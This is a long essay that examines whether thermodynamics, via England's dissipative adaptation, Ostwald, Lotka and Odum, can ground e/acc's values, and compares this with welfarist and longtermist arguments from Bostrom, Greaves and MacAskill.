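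In the other simulation, reported in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England let particles jostle and form and break bonds while a force pushed on them at a fixed frequency. Clusters emerged that resonated at that frequency, as a child's swing responds to well-timed pushes, and the extra work they absorbed helped to stabilize them. This is the best evidence that dissipation itself is selected, though it comes from a model in which structures could easily form, break apart and re-form, so the reversal term did not interfere.

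England's later work points to a different quantity. Pavel Chvykov, Thomas Berrueta and colleagues, including England, published *Low rattling* in Science in 2021. They put three small robots inside a ring. Each had two flapping arms and could travel only by pushing against the others. When the arms flapped in a regular pattern, the group kept falling into a few orderly "dances". When the researchers made the flapping more random, the order faded.

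They explained the dances by "rattling", a measure of how violently and randomly the drive makes a configuration move. The time the group spends in a configuration with rattling *r* is roughly proportional to exp(−*γr*), where *γ* is a constant close to 1. A configuration with two units less rattling should therefore be about seven times as common. The idea is that a system leaves violent configurations quickly and stays in calm ones. A configuration can be calm because it absorbs energy in an orderly way or because it absorbs hardly any. So the robots are evidence that driven matter adapts to its drive, but not that it adapts by dissipating more.

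Research since then has mostly focused on very small quantum systems. *Energetics of self-organization in a dissipative two-site quantum system* (2025) works out the motion and energy flows of a two-site system driven by single pulses of light. The paper also says that an experiment on self-organizing biomolecules has verified a relation of England's type. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) applies the idea to a standard model of a two-state system in contact with its environment. It cites a study by Thiago Werlang, Maurício Matos and Daniel Valente on the emergence of both "energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviors" in such systems. Physicists are still establishing when a two-state system seeks energy and when it avoids it, so this research is far from providing a forecast about civilizations.

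### Why dissipation need not keep rising

England encouraged some of the grander readings. In 2014 he told Quanta Magazine that if you shine light on a random clump of atoms for long enough, it should not be so surprising that you get a plant. He was much more careful in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (England, 2015), a short overview for other scientists. There he warned that a system that has absorbed a lot of work in the past may not be able to keep doing so, and that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet".

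A singer who holds the right note can make a wine glass absorb enough energy to shatter. The third term measures only past dissipation, which is high for the shards even though they now absorb almost no energy. Similarly, a forest fire releases solar energy stored over decades in a few days and leaves ash that won't burn. England concluded that we cannot generally assume dissipation rates must increase over time. This caveat rules out the simplest version of e/acc's argument, though he wrote it seven years before the movement began and does not appear to have commented publicly on e/acc.

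People often confuse England's hypothesis with the principle of maximum entropy production, which does concern present rates. The principle holds that a complex system with a steady flow of energy through it settles into the state that produces entropy as fast as its constraints allow. It became attractive in 1975, when the climate scientist Garth Paltridge used it to reproduce the Earth's pattern of temperatures from the equator to the poles without modelling the winds in detail. Roderick Dewar tried to derive it from statistical physics in 2003, but critics found gaps in the proof. They also object that a modeller can explain away almost any failed prediction by adding another constraint.

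Close to equilibrium, the opposite can hold. When a current of 3 amperes flows through two resistors side by side, one of 1 ohm and one of 2 ohms, 2 amperes go through the first and 1 through the second, and together they give off 6 watts of heat. If the current maximized heat, all of it would go through the larger resistor and produce 18 watts. The actual split produces the least heat possible. Ilya Prigogine, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1977, turned this kind of observation into a principle of *minimum* entropy production, and England says that dissipative adaptation is consistent with it. Near equilibrium, England's theory requires only that a system produce some extra entropy while it settles down, after which its rate of production can be as low as possible. His theory could therefore be right even if the maximum principle is wrong.

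### The need for a drive and a heat bath

England's comparison of futures applies to a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature (a heat bath) while something outside does work on it. The bath has to be large enough to absorb heat without warming up; otherwise *Q*/*T* would not measure the entropy released. If nothing drives the system, *w* is zero and the third term disappears, leaving only the terms for energy and ease of reversal.

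The Earth comes close to meeting these conditions because sunlight arrives from outside and heat escapes into cold space. The universe as a whole does not, because as far as anyone knows there is nothing outside it to drive it or absorb its heat. According to the LessWrong essay, overlooking this is the main error in e/acc's use of the theory.

England's own description of bacteria in a flask fits the universe better. The flask has no outside drive, and the bacteria live on chemical energy that was in the broth at the start. England calls their growth a "mere transient" on the way to equilibrium, by which time they will have outgrown the flask, starved and disintegrated. A civilization that fed on the stars would also be living on a stock that nothing replenishes. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), which restates England's bound, allows the heat of replication to come from either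 stored energy or an outside drive. Such a civilization could therefore grow, but the third term gives no reason to expect that it would.

An e/acc supporter might reply that the theory still applies to every part of the universe that receives energy from another part. The LessWrong essay agrees that most parts probably qualify in some way, but then the prediction depends on where one draws the boundary. A commenter on the essay suggests drawing it around a box of air 100 metres above the ground. Sunlight passes straight through the air, so if something in the box managed to catch it, we would say that dissipation had favoured that thing. Extend the box down to the soil, which was going to turn the same light into heat anyway, and most of the advantage disappears. The commenter offers this in England's defence, because somewhere among all the possible boxes there may be one in which life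 wins. But a theory that works for some well-chosen boxes cannot tell us what the largest box will do. (On that scale, the essay's author adds, black holes produce so much entropy that life makes no difference to the total.)

### What the e/acc notes can take from England

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* opens by saying, correctly, that life arose away from equilibrium, since nothing can grow or copy itself at equilibrium. But it presents England's hypothesis as historical fact. It also makes copying part of the process, whereas Perunov and colleagues stress that their argument does not refer to self-replication or natural selection. By their argument, a resonating cluster of particles would count as adapted even if it never copied itself.

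The next claim, that futures with more captured free energy and more entropy are *exponentially* more probable, draws on a real exponential relationship. A physicist could accept a narrower version, which applies to a driven system in contact with a heat bath and compares outcomes that have the same energy, are equally disordered and are equally easy to undo. Among these, the system is exponentially more likely to reach the outcomes for which it reliably absorbs more work along the way. The notes drop these conditions. They also go from the work a system has already absorbed to the work it will go on absorbing, a step England warned against in 2015.

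The notes are more accurate when they connect evolution with energy. Two bacteria do use more free energy than one. Perunov and colleagues model a population with two kinds of replicator as one of their two examples, and find that the direction in which it evolves is linked to the work it dissipates. But this does not make evolution a special case of a drive towards dissipation. Under England's bound, a fragile replicator can outgrow a durable one that releases the same amount of heat, and where food is scarce, a strain that uses it efficiently can outgrow a wasteful one.

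The physics doesn't support the claims about intelligence, firms and capitalism. Nobody has written down the reversal probability of a company or measured the work a market absorbs while producing a new technology. The equations also have no term for intelligence, which a thermodynamic bias towards smarter civilizations would require. They describe a brain and a hurricane by the same quantities, namely their energy, how easily they fall apart, and the work they absorbed while forming.

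## Deriving duties from energy: Ostwald, Verdon and the is-ought problem

If England's conditions held everywhere, and matter tended towards civilizations that capture and dissipate ever more energy, Verdon and bayeslord would be right about where the universe is heading. But they would still need to explain why anyone should help bring that about.

David Hume described this gap in 1740, in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He observed that writers on morality would reason about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly switch to "ought" and "ought not". He wrote that an "ought" expresses something new, so the writer should give a reason for it. For example, the fact that a mushroom is poisonous does not by itself imply that you shouldn't eat it. You also have to assume that you shouldn't poison yourself, which people rarely say because it is so obvious. The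 argument in the e/acc notes depends on the assumption that we should promote whatever the universe tends towards, which is far from obvious.

G. E. Moore's argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903) counts against closing the gap by defining "good" as "favoured by thermodynamics", the way "bachelor" is defined as "unmarried man". Moore argued that no such definition works, because we can always sensibly ask whether the thing it describes is good. Nobody who knows the words wonders whether bachelors are married, but someone can know exactly how much energy a process dissipates and still wonder whether the process is good. Moore used this argument against the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who he thought confused "more evolved" with "better", and pointed out that the "fittest" who survive are only those fittest to survive, not necessarily the best.

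Moore's open question argument doesn't rule out that goodness might turn out to be dissipation, even though the two words differ in meaning. For most of history people could sensibly wonder whether water was a compound, and it is one. But chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, because this explains how it freezes, boils and splits into two gases. A thermodynamic theory of goodness would have to explain the things we already recognize as good, and it has trouble with the gas flare, which would count as no worse than the power station.

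### Ostwald's energetic imperative

Wilhelm Ostwald, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1909, tried to derive ethics from energy a century before e/acc. He thought that mind was a form of energy. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ostwald, Wilhelm (1853–1932)*, he based his theory of values on the law of entropy because the concept of value would be meaningless in a world where time could run backwards. He had a point, since nobody would need to be careful with milk if spilt milk flowed back into the jug. He later recalled comparing the dissipation of energy to the sin against the Holy Ghost, the only sin that God never forgives.

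Ostwald turned this into a command fairly late in his career. *Technische Energetik* gives the German as "Vergeude keine Energie, verwerte sie!", or "Squander no energy, put it to use!" Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes a fuller version from 1912, "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it."

Ostwald also wanted to rank cultures by efficiency, the share of the energy they consume that ends up in a useful form. The sociologist Max Weber attacked the idea in a 1909 review, translated in 1984 as *"Energetic" Theories of Culture*. According to *Ostwald, Weber und die 'energetischen Grundlagen' der Kulturwissenschaft*, Weber thought Ostwald was wrongly treating the concepts of natural science as absolute. In the review, Weber also mocked the industrialist Ernest Solvay's institute for publishing "voluminous calculations" of the social use-value of work.

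Such calculations are flawed because physical measurements alone can't determine efficiency. Efficiency is useful energy divided by total energy, and while a physicist can measure the total, what counts as useful depends on what someone wants the energy for. An old-fashioned light bulb turns about 5 per cent of its electricity into light and the rest into heat. It is about 5 per cent efficient as a reading lamp, but 95 per cent efficient or more for a farmer who uses it to warm newly hatched chicks.

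### Thermoethics

In *Xenology*, a study of how we might deal with extraterrestrials, Freitas (1979) proposed "thermoethics", a set of moral rules meant to bind any living being, whatever its chemistry. The main rule is that living beings should always act to minimize the total entropy of the universe. From it he derived three duties, in order of priority: to destroy nothing, to preserve what exists, and to create more order. Vidal adopted the scheme and applied it to human actions. In his view, killing is wrong because it destroys the organization of a trillion cells, and burning a library because it destroys knowledge.

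Entropy is a poor measure of either loss. Burning a half-kilogram book releases about 8 million joules, which raises the entropy of a room at 20 °C by about 27,000 joules per kelvin. A million characters of text, at eight bits each, correspond to at most 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per kelvin. The words therefore account for less than a billionth of a billionth of the total, and burning a book of random letters would raise the entropy just as much. Vidal is right that burning libraries is wrong, but he can't have derived that from the increase in entropy.

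Thermoethics and the e/acc notes give nearly opposite advice. Ostwald, Freitas and Vidal regard dissipation as a loss we should minimize. Verdon and bayeslord want more entropy sooner, at least where they come closest to valuing it for itself. In practice, both sides want to capture starlight. Vidal cites David Criswell's 1985 estimate that the Sun sends into space, per person on Earth, about 4 trillion times the 20 kilowatts that someone in a rich country uses. He concludes that going to the stars to put their energy to work is thermoethical. The two sides differ over the gas flare, which Ostwald's followers would have to put out but anyone who wanted entropy for its own sake could leave burning.

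Ostwald and Verdon both accept that free energy, once dissipated, can't be recovered. Ostwald treats this as a reason for thrift, while Verdon treats it as a guide to the direction we should take. If the second law implied either duty, whoever derived the other would have made a logical mistake, and nobody has found one. They disagree because they held different values before they considered the physics.

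An e/acc supporter might object, with some justification, that Ostwald got the physics wrong. According to *Thermodynamics in Wilhelm Ostwald's Physical Chemistry* (2022), his understanding of the second law ignored entropy and irreversibility, which Max Planck emphasized. This fits badly with a theory of values that starts from entropy. But Freitas and Vidal made entropy central and still sided with Ostwald. Vidal also quotes a report that Ilya Prigogine, who studied matter far from equilibrium, wanted children all over the planet to be taught an "entropy ethics" whose principle is to use energy efficiently to create order.

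Freitas does come close to e/acc on one point. He gives beings more rights the more ordered they are, and his "Rule of Submission" requires a species to accept what a more ordered one does to it, provided the information gained exceeds the entropy suffered. People could therefore have to give way to beings ranked above them under a rule against entropy, just as they could under a rule favouring it, because neither rule takes account of how people's lives go.

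### Lotka, Odum and maximum power

Ostwald also taught Alfred Lotka, the scientist whose ideas come closest to e/acc's. *How Much Fascism in the Maximum Power Principle?* (Majaca 2026), an essay in the art journal e-flux, traces the line from Ostwald to Lotka. Lotka studied in Leipzig in the winter of 1901–2, when Ostwald was lecturing there on energy. In 1922 Lotka argued that natural selection favours organisms that capture more of the available energy, and so increases the total flow of energy through life as far as the supply allows. The ecologist Howard Odum and Richard Pinkerton extended the argument to all open systems in 1955. Odum later named it the maximum power principle and proposed it as a "fourth law of thermodynamics", though physicists have not adopted it as one.

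Odum and Pinkerton were interested in useful power, which differs from both efficiency and dissipation. Suppose a 10-volt battery with an internal resistance of 1 ohm runs an ideal motor that lifts weights. At a current of *I* amperes, the battery gives up 10*I* watts. Its internal resistance turns *I*² watts of this into heat, so the motor lifts with a power of *I*(10 − *I*) watts.

| Current | Power that lifts | Heat in the battery | Efficiency |
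|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ampere | 9 watts | 1 watt | 90% |
| 5 amperes | 25 watts | 25 watts | 50% |
| 10 amperes | 0 watts | 100 watts | 0% |

Someone who hated waste would draw 1 ampere or less to make the battery last a long time. The maximum power principle predicts that competitors for energy will end up near 5 amperes, where the motor lifts fastest and half the energy is wasted. Someone who wanted to produce entropy as soon as possible would jam the motor and draw 10 amperes. The same equations describe all three cases, so even a physicist who knew them perfectly could not choose a current without knowing what the battery was for.

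Lotka's claim is a forecast about competition, and it is a better basis for e/acc's economics than England's theorem because firms and species do compete for energy. But it too is conditional, since the flow of energy grows only while there is "an unutilized residue of matter and available energy" (Lotka, quoted in Majaca). When none is left, those that use energy sparingly may have the advantage.

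Majaca objects on political grounds, arguing that counting energy and clearing people off land have long gone together. She traces the habit back to John Locke, who described uncultivated land as "waste". In 1954 Odum and his brother Eugene measured the energy budget of an entire coral reef at Enewetak, in the Marshall Islands. When people fish a reef, they carry some of its energy ashore, so the system has no clear boundary. Enewetak's reef had one because the US Navy had removed the islanders seven years earlier and sent them to a smaller atoll, where they nearly starved. Majaca sees the same habit in Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in February 2026 defended AI's electricity use by comparing it with all the energy it takes to raise a human being.

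None of this shows that Lotka was wrong about natural selection, and states were seizing land long before anyone wrote about maximum power. Majaca's criticism is much stronger against people who use the principle to decide what *should* happen. If a high flow of energy is the standard, then people who use little energy are wasting their land, and the standard gives no reason not to replace them with people who would use more. Vidal makes a similar value judgment in calling starlight wasted, because light is wasted only if somebody has a better use for it.

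### Following what cannot be stopped

Perhaps the tendency needs no justification because nobody can escape it. The writer Michelle Santiago Cortés quotes an e/acc manifesto's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". But in a passage that appears in *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, Verdon and bayeslord also want to "accelerate the advent" of the limit the process is heading towards.

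These two ideas are in tension. If nothing can stop the process, telling people to follow it is as pointless as telling them to obey gravity. But if people can stop it, the tendency alone gives them no reason to follow or resist it, just as a river's tendency to flood is no reason not to build levees.

An e/acc supporter could say that the outcome is fixed but we can affect how soon it comes. Advice to hurry would then make sense, but it would be good advice only if the outcome were good. Death is also inevitable, and hardly anyone sees that as a reason to hasten it.

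It is more plausible that people can resist the tendency but lose something by doing so. A country that gives up a powerful technology may well end up poorer than its neighbours, or dominated by one of them. That is a serious reason to adopt the technology, but it depends on people's wish not to be poor or conquered, and it would be just as good a reason if thermodynamics had nothing to do with it. Even apokrisis, a pseudonymous user of The Philosophy Forum who wants to use thermodynamics to bypass the is-ought problem, accepts that people remain free to act against a forecast. Apokrisis replied "Yes of course" when asked whether people who had calculated how they would vote could then vote the other way.

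A reader of the e/acc notes made the point more vividly in a comment beneath them. Your mother has cancer. Her doctor says that he could treat it but that this would be wrong, because the will of the universe is for the cancer to consume her, so that her nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus can nourish younger living things. He spends the rest of the visit explaining what will happen to her nitrogen in the soil. He may be right about all of it. (The commenter asked whether anyone found the doctor persuasive, and somebody answered "yes".)

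Another commenter, replying to a similar objection about viruses, said that life, which captures free energy to preserve itself, is the thing worth expanding, and that the idea was never to let everything happen. This position is sensible, and it lets the doctor treat the cancer. But growth and decay both obey thermodynamics, so the preference for growth is the commenter's own value judgement and doesn't follow from the physics. The position also gives a strange reason to save your mother, since on this view she matters only for what she adds to the spread of life.

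### Verdon's reply: values are selected too

Verdon answers the critics who cite Hume in a Twitter thread. He first mocks them by claiming that one can derive what ought to be ("what is probable") from the equations of thermodynamics, then admits that he is "purposefully misconstruing" the two definitions. He seriously argues, however, that the two definitions will converge. In his account, what people think they ought to do depends on values they get from their culture, and cultures compete. Those that help their members to grow will outlast the rest, so "the value systems that survive" will be the ones that favour growth.

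This argument is better than its tone suggests. Verdon's critics got their values from the same history as everyone else, though they sometimes write as if they could judge the universe from outside. If selection shaped those values, it is presumably still at work, and a morality that condemns growth will tend to lose adherents to one that doesn't, even if nobody refutes it. Eventually everyone who is left will approve of what was going to happen anyway, so Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" will still exist in logic but make no difference to anyone's life.

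Verdon's theory can explain the decline of the Shakers, a Christian sect whose members give up sex. They had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. Their decline shows that celibacy is a bad way to maintain a sect's numbers, but it leaves open whether the Shakers were right about how to live. A Shaker who foresaw the decline in 1850 would not have gained a reason to marry.

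What happens therefore converges with what the survivors *believe* ought to happen, and survivors can be wrong. If slave-owning societies had outgrown all the others, their descendants would approve of slavery, and we could predict their approval without sharing it.

If growth-loving values spread, as Verdon says, because they make the people who hold them more numerous and powerful, their spread is no evidence that growth is good. They would spread that way whether or not it was. This undermines one defense of the argument open to a moral realist, who thinks there are truths about value to discover. The realist might treat survival as evidence, and say that long-lived moralities are perhaps close to the truth, as theories that physicists have relied on for centuries probably are. But good physical theories survive partly because they are true, since engineers who rely on a false one may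 build bridges that fall down.

His forecast is also shaky, apart from his attempt to base it on England's physics. Values can spread without helping the people who hold them to multiply. The Catholic Church has required celibacy of most of its priests for about nine centuries, but unlike the Shakers, it has always been able to teach its values to many children of other people. South Korea went from poverty to wealth and heavy energy use within two generations, and in 2024 its birth rate was about 0.75 children per woman. A culture can climb the Kardashev scale and still have too few descendants to carry on its values.

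### Whether welfarism does any better

Welfarists can't derive their values from facts either. John Stuart Mill tried to show that happiness is desirable by pointing out that people desire it, and Moore criticized him as severely as he did Spencer. Vidal thinks everyone moves from "is" to "ought" sooner or later, so the only real issue is how to do it well. He argues that humans need biodiversity, so we should promote it, and he expects nobody to challenge this. Hardly anyone would, but only because hardly anyone doubts the missing premise that human needs matter, which a welfarist would supply.

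Welfarists say that they know this premise from experience and reflection. A woman with a kidney stone learns that the pain is bad by feeling it, not by inferring it from facts about her nerves. On reflection, she sees that the pain would be no better if a stranger had it instead. She can then compare the principle that everyone's suffering matters with her judgements about particular cases, and revise whichever seems less secure. The thermodynamic account has no such starting point, because nobody has ever learned from experience that entropy is good.

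Experience may show the welfarist that pain is bad, but it doesn't show that welfare is the only thing that matters, or that twice as many happy people would be twice as good.

The philosopher Sharon Street challenges even the starting point. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Ancestors who thought it good to survive and to care for their children left more descendants than those who did not. Had we evolved to live like lions, we might well think differently about killing the young. Realists hold that there are truths about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If selection had no connection with these truths, it would be an astonishing coincidence if it had led us to them. Street considers it poor science to say instead that our ancestors reproduced better because they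 grasped the truth. Parents who value their children feed them, which explains the attitude whether or not it is true. She concludes that value depends on our attitudes, which doesn't mean that nothing matters.

The belief that pain is bad looks vulnerable to Street's argument, since creatures that hated injury lived longer. Some welfarists reply that they don't need a theory about pain, because its badness is part of what it feels like. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that natural selection easily explains why we favour our own children, but not why anyone would believe that a stranger's good counts as much as their own. They attribute that belief to reason, but it could also be an accident of culture, so their reply weakens Street's argument without defeating it.

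The argument counts more against e/acc. We would expect selection to produce a love of growth, power and descendants, and Verdon explains it that way in his reply to Hume. If such an origin discredits a value, it discredits growth more than concern for strangers. And if Street is right that value depends on attitudes, welfare matters because almost everyone cares about it, while very few people care about dissipation.

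Verdon's complaint that pleasure is easy to game is more practical. Experiments on rats provide a worse example than his TikTok user. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. In experiments of this kind, rats have pressed the lever thousands of times an hour, and some have neglected food until they starved. A society that set out to maximize pleasure might do something similar to people.

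Some neuroscientists suspect that such electrodes cause craving more than enjoyment. If so, lever presses were a bad measure of pleasure, and the rats were not enjoying themselves. If the rats were in bliss, then a hedonist, who thinks welfare consists of pleasure alone, has to say that their lives were going well until they starved. But many welfarists are not hedonists. They think a good life also requires things like friendship and achievement, or getting what one would want on reflection, which pressing a lever does little to provide.

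No instrument measures all that, whereas energy use is easy to measure. This is a good reason to use energy as a rough indicator of how a civilization is doing, but it doesn't show that energy is what matters. A student games an exam by getting higher marks without learning more. To accuse someone of gaming a measure, we need an idea of what the measure was for. Verdon can tell that the TikTok user's high score is worthless only because he already has some notion of a day well spent. That notion can't be about energy, because the phone would have used about as much power if its owner had spent the day learning Greek on it.

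## Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" and the longtermist case for future lives

A day well spent still takes energy, even if energy use can't tell us which days those were. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives the universe's energy could support and what we lose by leaving it unused. He opens with stars that light and heat "empty rooms" while our stock of negentropy degrades into entropy. (Negentropy is the gap between the present entropy and the highest it could reach, so it shrinks as free energy runs out.)

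Like Ostwald, and unlike the e/acc notes at their most literal, Bostrom counts the growth of entropy as a loss. Ostwald's rule left open what counts as a good use of energy. Bostrom's answer is that an advanced civilization could use it to support "sentient beings living worthwhile lives". By that standard, a power station whose electricity ran machines that benefited nobody would be as wasteful as a gas flare.

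### Counting the lives

Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. According to one estimate he cites, a planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology could draw enough power from a star to do 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain does roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer, and Bostrom thinks that simulating a mind's surroundings would add little. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, 10³⁸ potential lives are lost for every century that settling the supercluster is delayed. That is about 3 × 10²⁸ per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

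People who doubt that a computer could have experiences can use his second estimate. He supposes that an average star could support 10 billion biological humans. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom gives no figures in watts, but calculating the power available per mind shows why his two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Divided among 10²⁵ digital minds, that is 40 watts each, about twice what a human brain uses. A population of 10 billion people would have 4 × 10¹⁶ watts each, or 2,000 times what all of humanity uses today. The digital estimate therefore requires computers to capture nearly all the starlight, most of which biological settlers would leave unused, but it doesn't require them to be more energy-efficient than brains.

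The astronomer Milan Ćirković had already published a much larger figure, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, which he derived from the rate at which entropy increases. Bostrom declined to use it as a lower bound because it depends on a civilization being able to use all the lost negentropy to support lives, and no known technology comes close to that.

He also assumes that the lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption because people commonly think even present lives are worthwhile, and a civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least the minimum conditions for a good life. Such a civilization might still not provide them.

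### Ten million years for one percentage point

If one second is worth 10²⁹ lives, bringing expansion forward by a second looks better than almost anything else a philanthropist could do. An accelerationist could accept the argument up to this point, but Bostrom goes on to argue that safety matters more than speed, because we might never settle the supercluster at all.

He states his main result without the algebra, which is short. Suppose that a settled supercluster produces value at a steady rate until its stars burn out, *T* years from now. Let *p* be the probability that we ever settle it and *d* the length of any delay. The expected value is then proportional to *p*(*T* − *d*). If we raise *p* by a small amount Δ, we can afford a delay that satisfies

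(*p* + Δ)(*T* − *d*) = *pT*, which gives *d* = *T*Δ/(*p* + Δ).

Galaxies last for billions of years. Even if *T* is only one billion years and we were almost certain to succeed anyway, one more percentage point of safety is worth a delay of about 10 million years. If our chance of success is only 50%, it is worth a delay of nearly 20 million years. By the same arithmetic, a two-year pause in AI development would be worth the delay if it cut existential risk by two ten-millionths of a percentage point.

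Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian's priorities "one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. His readers seem to have accepted this, because the phrase in his title has changed meaning. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom used it for the value lost by delaying expansion, while later writers mostly use it for the value lost if expansion fails or goes wrong.

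The result depends on the total view. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short. Bostrom estimated that loss at about 40 years for each of the six billion people then alive. This would be a terrible disaster, but he placed it in the same range as the continuing toll of poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who held the person-affecting view would treat existential risk as one very important cause among several.

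Bostrom adds that some people alive today might live to enjoy the settled universe, if researchers learned to halt ageing in time. He thinks it would be unwise to put the chance of this below 1 per cent, given how bad people are at forecasting technology. Those who survived might gain billions of years of experience, so even a small chance could be worth a great deal, but they would gain nothing if the technology arrived after their deaths. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. Bostrom has returned to this trade-off in later work on the timing of advanced AI. A total utilitarian should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict.

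So people who see no value in creating extra lives may have the strongest reason to hurry, and that reason is unrelated to thermodynamics.

### Strong longtermism in dollars

Bostrom addressed utilitarians, while Greaves and MacAskill write for a wider audience in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They divide strong longtermism into a claim about value and a claim about duty.

The claim about value concerns the decisions they consider most important today, which are how to spend money when any cause is allowed and which career to choose. In these decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does most of its good there. The far future begins surprisingly late, perhaps a hundred years from now.

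To support this, Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many people are still to come. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species, there will be about 10¹⁴ future lives. If people settle the solar system, there could be 10²⁷, and if they settle the Milky Way, 10³⁶. With digital minds, these three figures become 10¹⁸, 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵. The largest scenarios dominate the expected number, since even a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² to it. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, which they consider cautious, and repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for more sceptical readers.

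They then compare what $100 buys. Spending it on malaria nets saves about 0.025 lives in the near future. The other rows show the expected gain in future lives, or its equivalent in value.

| $100 spent on | If 10²⁴ lives are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
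| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The last column assumes that nobody ever leaves Earth and that no digital minds ever exist. Even under those assumptions, AI safety beats malaria nets by a factor of 4,000. A longtermist can therefore care a great deal about AI risk without expecting, or even wanting, civilization to spread through space.

The AI row also has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming century, though experts tend to say 1 to 10 per cent. They also assume that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove 1 per cent of that risk, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for either assumption. They were writing in 2021, when the only major foundation that focused on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it,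 and they say this neglect is crucial to their argument.

They acknowledge two other weak points, one being that we may have no idea what would help the distant future. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to do so might have spread Christianity by force and never thought of encouraging science. They answer that we can only act on our best estimates, and that work meant to make AI safer is more likely to succeed than to backfire.

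The other is what philosophers call fanaticism, the pursuit of huge gains at tiny odds. Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, yet most of us would save the thousand. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a theory that forbids such gambles must at some point refuse an arbitrarily larger prize because its odds are very slightly worse. They add that one in 100,000 isn't such a small chance, since cyclists wear helmets on 35-mile rides to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. The second reply works better for governments than for individuals, because in their example a donor who gives $10,000 changes the risk by one in ten billion.

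The claim about duty is that we ought to choose an option that is close to best for the far future. This doesn't follow from the claim about value, because there may be good things that nobody has to do. Greaves and MacAskill add the premise that we ought to do nearly the best we can if the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral constraint stands in the way. For example, someone who gives to AI safety instead of malaria nets breaks no promise and spends no more money. The premise doesn't license atrocities for the sake of the future. Greaves and MacAskill deny, for instance, that longtermism would justify the guillotine even if the French Revolution helped bring about liberal democracy.

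Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects the idea that high stakes override other moral considerations in this way. He also appeals to the non-identity problem. Any policy that shapes the distant future also changes who is born, so people in a worse future usually can't complain that we made them worse off, because otherwise they would never have existed. Greaves and MacAskill answer that this would equally excuse us from fighting climate change, most of whose victims haven't been born. They would say that letting the climate deteriorate for a short-term gain may be wrong whoever the victims turn out to be.

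Even if the argument succeeds, its implications may be limited. Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments for longtermism establish only a minimal version of it and leave open whether a more expansive version is true.

### A bigger future and a better one

On the total view, the value of settling more stars depends on the average welfare of the lives it adds. If that average is zero, expansion adds no value, and if the average life is worse than no life at all, each newly settled star system makes things worse.

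History gives some reason to worry about how good the average future life would be. Humanity has already enormously increased the number of farmed animals, and tens of billions of them now live in misery every year. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays that MacAskill wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse, suggests that their suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human well-being over the last few centuries. Humanity could easily have afforded to treat them better. Bostrom considers it a weak assumption that future lives would be worth living, and this history counts against his view.

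Bostrom's calculation also treats all settled futures as equally good. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that the differences between them may matter more than whether we survive. He defines "Surviving" as the probability that we avoid a future worth roughly nothing, and "Flourishing" as the value of the future if we avoid that, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. To illustrate, he puts Surviving at 80 per cent and Flourishing at 10 per cent, close to his own views. If we removed all risk to survival, we would gain 20 per cent × 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. If we left the risk alone but made every surviving future as good as feasible, we would gain 80 per cent × 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much.

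This doesn't make Flourishing 36 times as important in practice, since nobody can solve either problem completely. A gain of one percentage point on Flourishing is worth eight times as much as the same gain on Surviving, but it may be far harder to achieve. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his position and claims only that the two kinds of work are in the same range of priority.

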